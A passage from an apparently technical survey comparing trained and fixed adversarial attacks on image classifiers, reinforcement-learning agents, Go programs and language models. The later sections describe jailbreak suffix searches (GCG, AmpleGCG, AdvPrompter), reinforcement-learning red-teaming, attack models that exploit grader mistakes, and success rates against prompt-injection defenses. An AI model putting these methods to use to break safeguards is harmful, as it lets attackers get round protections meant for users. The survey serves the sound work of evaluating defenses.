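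Better starting points helped far more than a better update rule. Switching from random starts to ODI lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, and switching from PGD's rule to the learned one lowered it by another 0.12. (This assumes that the ODI attack also used the margin loss, which Yang and colleagues do not state.)

The small lead over ODI is probably real, since it appeared on every classifier and repeat runs in a related test differed by only about 0.02 points. The lead averaged 0.12 points on both the four defenses used in training and the eight others. Optimizers trained separately for each classifier came within 0.03 points of MAMA on every one. MAMA therefore transferred better here than in the earlier 20-step test, where it barely beat PGD on unseen defenses.

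One possible reason is that PGD moves every pixel by a full 2/255 at each step, which is too coarse to settle near a maximum in a long attack. The learned rule can take smaller steps, which would help against almost any defense. If step size is the reason, a fixed attack with ODI's starting points and AutoAttack's automatic step sizes would close much of the gap, but Yang and colleagues did not include one. They did test automatic step sizes without ODI, and in that comparison a learned rule trained on the target still lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.33 points over 100 steps, so step size is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

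A shorter ODI attack helps estimate how much computation the learned rule saves. With 200 steps in total, ODI left accuracy at 57.50% on HYDRA, 55.11% on Pre-training and 43.76% on FastAT. Using ten times as many steps lowered these figures by 0.26, 0.15 and 0.26 points, and MAMA's learned rule lowered them by a further 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 points with no extra steps. If each tenfold increase in steps kept lowering accuracy by the same amount, ODI would need roughly three to ten times as many steps as MAMA to match it. The Overfitting classifier can't be used for this estimate because the shorter attack left its accuracy lower than the longer one did, so the two experiments probably used different versions of it. These results are decent evidence for Claim 1, leaving aside the computation needed for training.

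Claim 3 remains open. On AWP, AutoAttack left 6,004 images correctly classified and MAMA left 5,998, so MAMA broke at least six images that AutoAttack missed. ODI left 6,010. If seven of the images ODI broke were ones that AutoAttack missed, the two fixed attacks together would leave 5,997, one fewer than MAMA. That could easily happen, because the two attacks are so different. Yang and colleagues report only averages, but a list of the images each attack broke would have settled the question without extra computation.

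### Changing the loss instead of the update rule

In Xiong and Hsieh's tests on a VGG-16 classifier trained with TRADES, the learned optimizer reduced accuracy to 48.38% after ten steps and 48.27% after 40. PGD with the same loss reached 48.30% in 100 steps, so the learned optimizer was faster but hardly stronger. A 100-step fixed attack with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss reduced accuracy to 45.94%. It must have broken at least 233 images that the learned attack missed after 40 steps. More steps would probably not have helped the learned attack much, since its last 30 lowered accuracy by only 0.11 points.

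The Carlini-Wagner loss is not always better. On a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, ten steps of the learned optimizer reduced accuracy to 53.00%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 53.68%. Yang and colleagues' results vary even more. With equal computation, switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the accuracy of AT-HE from 61.72% to 55.27% but raised that of YOPO from 45.98% to 46.88%.

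Learned update rules can be combined with different attack objectives. Yang and colleagues added learned rules to attacks with three objectives, and the rules lowered accuracy in every case, by 0.07 to 0.21 percentage points. One of these attacks, the multi-targeted attack, aims at each wrong class in turn. Without any learned component, it reduced accuracy on AT-HE to 53.81%, using slightly fewer steps than PGD. An evaluator with limited time should therefore try several objectives before training an optimizer for one of them.

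### A faster search that finds fewer failures

Meta Square Attack is the best example of an attack that satisfies Claim 1 but falls well short of Claim 3. Its trained controllers roughly halved the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy. On the FastAT classifier, however, they still left 49.8% accuracy after 5,000 queries, compared with 50.8% for the better hand-written schedule. Yatsura and colleagues list a white-box figure of 43.21% for the same model, so the controllers closed only one point of the more than seven-point gap between the hand-written schedule and the white-box result.

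The 49.8% was measured on 1,000 images and the white-box figure on the full test set, but the sampling error on 1,000 images is only about 1.6 points. The gap was smaller on another CIFAR-10 classifier (56.8% against 53.34%) and much larger on an ImageNet ResNet-50 (45.8% against 27.6%). Generators that never query the target do even worse, adding few errors to those that adversarially trained models already make.

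If a defense masks its gradients, a search that uses only scores could still find failures that gradient attacks miss. But AutoAttack already includes Square Attack for this purpose, so the trained controllers would have to beat ordinary Square Attack on such a defense. The models in Yatsura and colleagues' main comparison come from RobustBench, which excludes the clearest cases of masking.

### Why agents are different

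In all these experiments, the attacker needed one wrong answer on one image. A reinforcement learning agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, makes a long series of decisions, each based on an observation of its surroundings. The attacker may alter each observation by up to ε, which changes what the agent perceives but not where the robot is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these perturbations compound along the agent's path, unlike those in supervised learning.

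Suppose that at the first step an attacker can make the agent either stumble or take a wrong turn. If the agent stumbles, it loses 5 points immediately and nothing later. If it takes the wrong turn, it loses 2 points but reaches a ledge where one more perturbation will make it lose 10. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9, the agent loses 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 points from the wrong turn. An attack that optimizes only the current step will cause the stumble, and extra gradient steps will not change that, because its loss function does not include the points lost at the ledge.

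Some fixed attacks look ahead. MinQ pushes the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of its total future reward after that action. But a Q-value normally estimates the reward the agent would get if nobody attacked it again. Without another attack, the agent would walk safely away from the ledge, so its Q-value for the wrong turn would include the 2 points but not the 10.

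### Training the attacker as an agent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat the attack itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent's policy π is frozen and becomes part of the attacker's surroundings. The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ that it gives the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If the true state is s, the next state s′ has probability

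p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The agent chooses its action a based on the false observation, but the action's effect depends on the true state. The attacker receives a large penalty for any false observation outside the budget.

The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, so under mild conditions it has an optimal policy. That policy is the strongest possible attack on this agent within the budget. To approximate it, Zhang and colleagues train a network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. They clip the perturbation to the budget, let the agent act on the perturbed state, and give the network the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker doesn't need the agent's gradients but must run the agent for many episodes. Training may not find the optimum, which is why they put "optimal" in quotation marks.

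A small grid with a target and several traps illustrates the method. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell, and after training it repeatedly makes the agent walk into a trap. The agent uses an exact table of actions instead of a neural network, so the failure does not come from a network processing its input incorrectly. A policy that remembers earlier observations collects almost the full reward under the same attack.

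Their larger tests use four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, later attacked the same agents with a second learned attack, PA-AD. The table gives average reward, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The smoothed agents were trained to respond similarly to similar observations.

| Robot and agent | No attack | Best fixed attack | Zhang and colleagues' adversary | PA-AD |
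|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker, ordinary | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, ordinary | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Hopper, smoothed | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker, smoothed | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, smoothed | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant, smoothed | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

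In most rows, the best fixed attack is Robust Sarsa, which trains its own Q-function and then uses it the same way MinQ does. This training estimates rewards rather than optimizing the attack's success, so Robust Sarsa still counts as fixed here.

These differences are far larger than any in image classification. The attacks also caused different kinds of failure on the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents, where Robust Sarsa made the robot stop and the learned adversary made it move backward. The smoothed Ant agent kept about four-fifths of its reward under the best fixed attack and would have seemed fairly robust, but PA-AD pushed its reward below zero. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, such as the first learned adversary's 54-point advantage on the smoothed Hopper, which is well within the sampling error over 50 episodes.

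The learned and fixed attacks did not use equal amounts of computation. The learned adversaries were trained on the agents they attacked, and Zhang and colleagues report the best result from many training settings, as they also did for Robust Sarsa. More computation can overcome a fixed attack's weakness on a single image, but here it would not make the attack consider later steps. A fairer comparison would use a fixed attack that searches several steps ahead in a simulator, but neither paper tests one.

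### Dividing the work between learning and gradients

The attack is much harder to learn when the observation is an image, because the attacking network has to output a value for every pixel. Sun and colleagues therefore split the attack into two parts. A trained network, called the director, outputs how the agent's behavior should change. A gradient attack, called the actor, then searches for a perturbation that produces that change.

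If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the director simply names an action â. The actor then solves

max over s̃ within ε of s of [ π(â | s̃) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | s̃) ]

This is the same calculation as a targeted attack on a classifier with the margin loss. If the agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the perturbation budget allows. The director's choice is much simpler than choosing a whole perturbation, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels.

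Sun and colleagues prove that, even with this simplification, the best director gives an optimal attack if the actor solves its own problem exactly. This is because every perturbation affects the agent only through its action probabilities, and at least one optimal attack pushes those probabilities as far as possible in some direction. In practice, the actor finds only approximate solutions, and it needs white-box access to the agent.

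The table gives average scores for agents playing Atari games. The end-to-end adversary is Zhang and colleagues' method, trained for as many steps as the director.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | Best fixed attack | End-to-end adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
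| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |

The end-to-end adversary did little better than random noise and far worse than the fixed attacks, even though its formulation is optimal in theory. PA-AD was the strongest attack on all 13 agents that Sun and colleagues tested, though its lead on Seaquest was negligible. In Pong, it held the agent to the lowest possible score in all 1,000 games. Under the best fixed attack, the agent averaged −14, so it must have scored points in many games where it would have scored none under PA-AD. This result comes closer to satisfying Claim 3 than any of the image results.

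The budgets in these four games were only 0.05 to 0.19 of one brightness level. Storing the image in whole brightness levels would round such changes away, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software rescales them. Agents this fragile are also easy to attack, so the results on the smoothed robots are better evidence of what learning adds.

### Agents trained against a learned adversary

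Zhang and colleagues also trained agents and adversaries in alternation, much as RNN-Adv does with classifiers. Sun and colleagues tested the strongest of these agents and found that on two of the four robots, the fixed Robust Sarsa attack now reduced reward more than the kind of adversary used in training. On Walker, the agent's average reward was 3,239 under Robust Sarsa, 3,663 under the learned adversary, and 1,224 under PA-AD.

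When Sun and colleagues alternated training with PA-AD instead, the reverse happened on Hopper, where the agent's reward was 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under Zhang and colleagues' adversary. As with jointly trained classifiers, testing an agent only against the adversary it trained with can overstate its robustness.

Recent evaluations use both kinds of attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests its agents against random noise, PGD, Robust Sarsa, another fixed attack and both learned adversaries, on the same four robots and with the same budgets. As part of its evaluation, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes the defended agent and trains a new attacker against it. This is a sensible standard because an adversary trained on an earlier agent may not threaten a new one.

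### Finding a weakness in Go programs

An attacker can also act in the agent's environment instead of altering its observations. With *adversarial policies*, the attacker is another player, limited by the rules of the game instead of a perturbation budget. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained such players against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

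KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Before each move it searches a tree of possible continuations, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the weights or gradients. A new adversary would lose nearly every game, so training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves to stronger ones as the adversary improves.

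The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

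Repeating the training against the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, meaning KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at ten million visits, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

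Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but it found a specific failure in KataGo that simpler attacks missed. None of the hand-written strategies that Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried worked well against the patched program, though one won almost half its games as white against the unpatched version. The comparison did not use equal computation, since training the adversary took about 2,200 days on one graphics card, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before. Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence for Claim 3.

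Once the learned attack had found the weakness, people could exploit it without a network. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also beat Leela Zero, another program with the same weakness, at 100,000 visits. The trained adversary's way of exploiting the weakness was too closely fitted to KataGo. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, partly because its search kept predicting the moves that KataGo would have made.

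### Defended programs and retrained adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary further against defended versions, and it then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

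In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defenses. They started with later versions of KataGo. They also put a program through nine rounds, and in each round it trained against the latest adversary and then faced a retrained one. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

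| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
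| Vision transformer, ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. A new adversary that played no part in the program's nine rounds of training almost stopped winning when the program searched more. The final adversary from those rounds did better at high search, but training it took 26% as much computation as training the defended program.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring attack. A person who knows that attack can defend against all of its variations about equally well, but the programs learned to defend only against the versions they had trained on. The exception was the gift attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early, less specialized version of the adversary. Training from the finished ring attack would probably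 have produced another variation on it.

A frozen learned adversary was therefore a poor test of a newly defended Go program, but retraining the adversary exposed new failures each time. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defended programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could train against many more attacks if finding them took less computation.

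## Attack models trained against language models

Like the Go adversaries, attack models trained against language models can be reused against a new defense or retrained for it. But they have to produce text, which rules out most methods that work on images.

### What changes with text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, and it gets the model to carry out the attacker's task instead.

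A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so PGD doesn't apply directly. Attacks usually have no perturbation budget, although attackers limit the length of the text they add and sometimes require it to read naturally.

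The standard fixed attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It adds a suffix s to a harmful request x and tries to make the model start its answer with a compliant opening y, by minimizing

L(s) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tests a few hundred of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A run of 500 steps with 512 tests each evaluates 256,000 candidates for one request, and the resulting suffix is usually gibberish. Amortizing this search is attractive because a trained language model can write a suffix in seconds.

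Success is also harder to measure. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but judging whether an answer is harmful requires a grader, which may be another language model or a list of phrases that signal refusal. The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the grader is to count a failure as a success. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. If the target never gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one false success is still 10% after ten attempts and 87% after 200.

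### Imitating a fixed search

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that GCG discards many suffixes that work, because a lower loss does not reliably mean a more successful attack. Suppose the compliant opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.99, for a loss of 2.39. Another gives every token 0.75, for a loss of 2.88. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, but the model will usually start with a refusal and then keep refusing.

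When Liao and Sun tested every candidate from the search instead of only the last one, success against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small safety-trained model, rose from 20% to 77% of 30 requests. They then collected about 58,000 successful suffixes for 318 requests and fine-tuned a language model q_φ to maximize

Σ log q_φ(s | x)

over these pairs. This is ordinary supervised training, and it needs neither gradients nor answers from the target once the search is over.

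The table gives results on 100 new requests. GCG can search separately for each request or run one search for suffixes that work on many requests.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Suffixes per request | Success | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches, last suffix | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, shared search, last suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
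| GCG, shared search, best of each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 3 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The results understate how well the separate searches work, because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests from those on which such searches had already failed. The shared search is the fairer comparison, and AmpleGCG beat it by five points with the same number of suffixes.

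The times leave out training. Liao and Sun drew their training data from searches on 445 requests, which would take around 540 hours at about 73 minutes per request. That is worthwhile if the alternative is a separate search for each of thousands of requests. But the shared search takes only six hours and its suffixes can be reused on any request, so AmpleGCG always needs more total computation than the shared search.

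AmpleGCG may have found failures that the fixed searches missed. The shared search succeeded on 45 of the 56 hard requests, while AmpleGCG succeeded on 54 with only 100 suffixes. So at least nine of AmpleGCG's successes were on requests that neither kind of GCG search had broken. However, Liao and Sun did not run a second shared search as a control, and some of the nine may be grading errors.

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) show in *AmpleGCG-Plus* how much measured success depends on the grader. When they required a second, stricter grader to agree, AmpleGCG's success with 100 suffixes fell from 93% to 81%. Their version, trained on about a hundred times as many suffixes selected with the stricter grader, reached 90% when both graders had to agree. In an earlier test, starting from a pretrained language model raised success from 74% to 96%, even though the suffixes are gibberish.

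Transfer to other models was uneven. With 100 suffixes per request, the generator trained on Llama-2 succeeded on 57% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 87% against Mistral-7B, both small models. The generator trained on Vicuna never succeeded against Llama-2, which has had much more safety training. Liao and Sun also trained a generator on four open models together. Against a 2024 version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 92% of requests, compared with 56% for the shared search. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on only three of 50 requests (6%), compared with one (2%) for the shared search.

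### Alternating search and fine-tuning

AmpleGCG can only learn from what GCG has already found. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, instead let the search and the attack model improve each other. They want an attack model whose suffixes s_φ(x) minimize

Σ [ L_target(x, s_φ(x)) + λ · L_read(x, s_φ(x)) ]

L_target is GCG's loss with more weight on the first tokens of the answer, which addresses the problem Liao and Sun found. L_read is high when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a low probability, so minimizing it favors readable text.

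Backpropagating through the suffix is difficult because its tokens are discrete and each one affects all the later ones. Training therefore alternates between two steps. The search step builds a better suffix token by token, choosing among 48 candidates that the attack model proposes for each position. It uses the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The learning step fine-tunes the attack model to make that suffix more likely, which improves the candidates for the next search.

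The table gives success rates in percent. The shared searches and AdvPrompter faced new requests, while the separate searches attacked the training requests directly.

| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | Shared GCG, 1 attempt | Shared GCG, 10 attempts | Separate GCG, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4 | 87.5 | 36.7 | 82.7 | 99.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 96.1 | 46.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
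| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 23.7 |

With one attempt, AdvPrompter was far weaker than a separate search, so the amortization gap is large. Extra attempts add little time, because AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while a separate search takes over 20 minutes. Training took about 16 hours on two graphics cards, roughly as long as 45 separate searches. As with AmpleGCG, one shared search took less time than training, about six hours.

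Llama-2 was a hard target, so the attack model rarely produced a successful attack to learn from. When Paulus and colleagues began by fine-tuning the attack model on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, its success rate on Llama-2 rose to 12.5% with one attempt and 46.1% with ten. An easier target can therefore provide the early successes that training needs.

AdvPrompter also improved AutoDAN, a fixed attack that writes readable suffixes one token at a time and uses the target's gradients to shortlist tokens. Replacing those shortlists with the trained model's proposals made AutoDAN about ten times faster, with similar or better success.

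Paulus and colleagues mainly graded attacks with a list of refusal phrases, which counted an attack as successful even when the suffix had changed the request into a harmless one that the target then answered. Scores fell under a stricter grader. With one attempt on Mistral, AdvPrompter led GCG 54.3 to 46.2 under the phrase list but trailed it 35.1 to 41.4 under the stricter grader, although they report that the order of the attacks stayed the same.

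An AdvPrompter trained on Vicuna-13B transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than suffixes from either fixed attack. Kumar and colleagues later tested it on GPT-4o, where it succeeded on 4% of requests, compared with 18% for their own generator.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no search to imitate. The attack model writes a prompt, the target answers, a grader turns the answer into a reward r, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

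E[ r(s) ] − λ · KL( q_φ ‖ p_ref )

where the second term penalizes the attack model for moving away from an ordinary language model p_ref. The target can be a complete system with filters around it, since the attacker needs only its responses.

Paulus and colleagues tried this in 2024, but their attacker only learned to attack a single request, not requests in general. They attribute this partly to the huge number of token choices and partly to sparse rewards, since most suffixes fail. Sparse rewards are a particular problem for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common training method. GRPO samples a group of prompts for one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every prompt fails, they all score the same and the group provides no training signal. When one prompt in a thousand works, 97% of groups of 32 contain no successful prompt.

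More informative rewards make training easier. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reward included the probability the target assigned to the desired answer, so one failed prompt could score higher than another. Their attacker also had five tries per session and received the target's response and the score after each one. For prompt injection, *Learning to Inject* (2026) combines a reward for getting the attacker's action carried out with one for completing the user's original task. The second reward requires the attacker to know whether the user's task succeeded, which is realistic in offline training or a developer's own tests but less so in a real attack.

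### Collapse onto a few attacks

Suppose three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An attacker that maximizes the expected reward should always write the first, although the second is nearly as good. An evaluator would learn about only one weakness, and a developer who fixed it might believe the model was safe.

In theory, the KL penalty prevents this. The attacker that maximizes the penalized objective writes each prompt s with probability proportional to p_ref(s) · exp(r(s)/λ). If p_ref considers the three prompts equally likely and λ = 0.1, the attacker writes the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. But training reinforces the prompts that the attacker happens to sample, so it can settle on an early success before it finds the others. Lowering λ makes this more likely, but raising it keeps the attacker close to harmless text.

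Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found that adding a reward for novelty did not reliably solve this. The attackers either still repeated themselves or produced varied prompts that didn't work. Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. In the example, it would write the three prompts 50%, 44% and 6% of the time. Their training loss is

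( log [ Z · q_φ(s) / R(s) ] )²

where R(s) is the reward and Z is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only if q_φ(s) = R(s)/Z, which is the desired distribution. It can also use prompts from earlier in training, so the attacker can keep learning from attacks that it no longer writes often.

Their reward multiplies a toxicity score by a measure of how natural the prompt is:

R(s) = exp( E[log p_toxic] / β ) · p_ref(s)^(1/γ)

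A small β makes the attacker favor the most toxic results, and a small γ makes it favor the most natural prompts. Balancing the two is difficult. Lee and colleagues give examples of grammatical prompts with nearly equal toxicity scores but log-likelihoods of −26 and −88 under p_ref, so the less likely prompt gets a far lower total reward.

They therefore added a second stage. They saved every prompt from the first stage that passed a minimum score for both toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on all of them with equal weight. This took under 5% of the total training time. They report that the resulting prompts were more varied and effective than those of other trained attackers, and that many worked on models not used in training, including Llama-3-70B. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) and *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) also sample in proportion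 to reward.

Collapse also occurs without reinforcement learning. When Liao and Sun randomly sampled 1,000 suffixes from AmpleGCG for a request, only 208 were distinct. A decoding method that penalizes similarity reached 99% success with 200 suffixes, while random sampling reached 94% with 1,000.

### What counts as a different attack

Most recent work still uses reinforcement learning but rewards diversity directly. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the attacker makes a series of attempts and gets a higher reward when an attempt differs from its earlier ones. On prompt injection, this restored diversity to nearly the level of one-shot prompting. Attackers trained without this reward gained nothing from additional attempts, even when instructed to vary them.

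A diversity reward works only if it measures the difference between prompts well. A common measure is the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that this distance depends heavily on what the attacker is asking for. Two prompts that use the same trick on different topics can be far apart, so an attacker may earn the reward without learning a second trick.

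CoFiBreak's reward compares attacks first by strategy and then by content, excluding the harmful request itself. Its attacker succeeded on 98.8% of requests within ten attempts and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. The models that judge strategy and diversity cost about $24 in fees per training run. But the list of strategies is fixed in advance, so the reward cannot recognize a new kind of attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also rewards coverage of a dictionary of strategies, then trains a model to resist the attacks found.

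Diversity may also help an attacker in unfamiliar conditions. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success within the training domain but raised it outside. Adding the term to a different combination of settings, the one that had worked best without it, made training collapse completely. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the range of attacks alongside the success rate, since the success rate can rise while the range narrows.

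### Attacks that fool the grader

An attacker trained on a grader's score will exploit the grader's mistakes if that is easier than breaking the target. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defense that trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. The attacker had to make the model output a particular phrase, and learned that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed only that language models tend to continue repeated text.

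A diversity reward does not solve this problem and could encourage an attacker to find several different grading errors. Lee and colleagues' naturalness term helps somewhat because it discourages odd text that happens to confuse the toxicity classifier. The more general safeguard is to judge the final attacks by a different standard from the one used in training. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

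### Twelve defenses and three kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 test is the broadest evidence on these attacks, but only four of its twelve results came from a trained attacker. The others came from a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts using the target's responses and a critic's scores. This search counts as a fixed attack here because it does not train that model.

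| Defense | How it works | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimized safety prompt | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training that disrupts harmful internal states | Trained attacker | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known injections | Trained attacker | Every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret key | Trained attacker | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
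| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompts that emphasize the user's task | Search | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on known injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with a different task | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The trained attacker succeeded against all four defenses it was tested on, but it's hard to tell how much the training contributed. On RPO, GCG reached 96%, only two points less than the trained attacker. For the other three, Nasr and colleagues report no fixed attack of comparable strength. They also gave the attack model the method section of each defense's paper and let it revise its prompts after seeing the responses. An untrained model with the same advantages might have broken some of the defenses too.

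The results against the Data Sentinel defense are the clearest sign that training mattered. The attacker's first prompts were simple and failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defense. The attacker's scores against the other defenses rose more gradually.

Training used 160 attempts per task, in 32 sessions of five. The search often needed fewer queries than that. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its median was between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. It was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, where its success rate with Spotlighting was 47%. The trained attacker and the search were never tested against the same defense, so the results don't show which is better.

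People did better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. Together, the participants succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the search also attacked, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. The comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. The trained attacker wasn't part of this comparison, so nobody knows how many of the remaining scenarios it would have broken.

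### Reusing an attacker or training a new one

Results against the Circuit Breakers defense show how much the choice of training target can matter. Kumar and colleagues applied the defense to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model on which they had trained their generator, and reused the generator without further training. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on none of their 100 test requests. On the full set of 520, it succeeded on ten, all among the 420 requests outside the test set, most of which had been used in training or validation. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against Circuit Breakers itself, and it succeeded on 100% of a different set of requests.

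Besides retraining, the two attacks differed in the kind of text they produced. The generator produced gibberish suffixes, while the reinforcement learning attacker produced natural language, which this defense may handle less well. Still, an evaluator who relied only on the reused generator would have concluded that the defense was nearly perfect.

Paulus and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B to refuse 2,000 of AdvPrompter's prompts. AdvPrompter's success rate on validation requests, with six attempts each, fell from 81.8% to 3.8%. When they trained AdvPrompter further against the fine-tuned model, it recovered to about a third of its success against the original model. The fine-tuning had made the model more robust, but much less so than the results before AdvPrompter's further training suggested.

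Recent evaluations increasingly train a new attacker for each defense. *PISmith* (2026) does this for prompt injection with only black-box access to the defended model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains separate attackers against the undefended model and each of two defended versions, so that a difference in attack success reflects the defense and not the attacker's familiarity with one version. It also treats an attacker that has trained on the test examples as the stronger threat. This is reasonable for measuring the worst case but doesn't show whether the attacker would succeed on a new task.

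The coding agent in *Claudini* improves the search algorithm instead of training an attack model. Its best algorithm, developed on unrelated models, succeeded on 100% of test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method.
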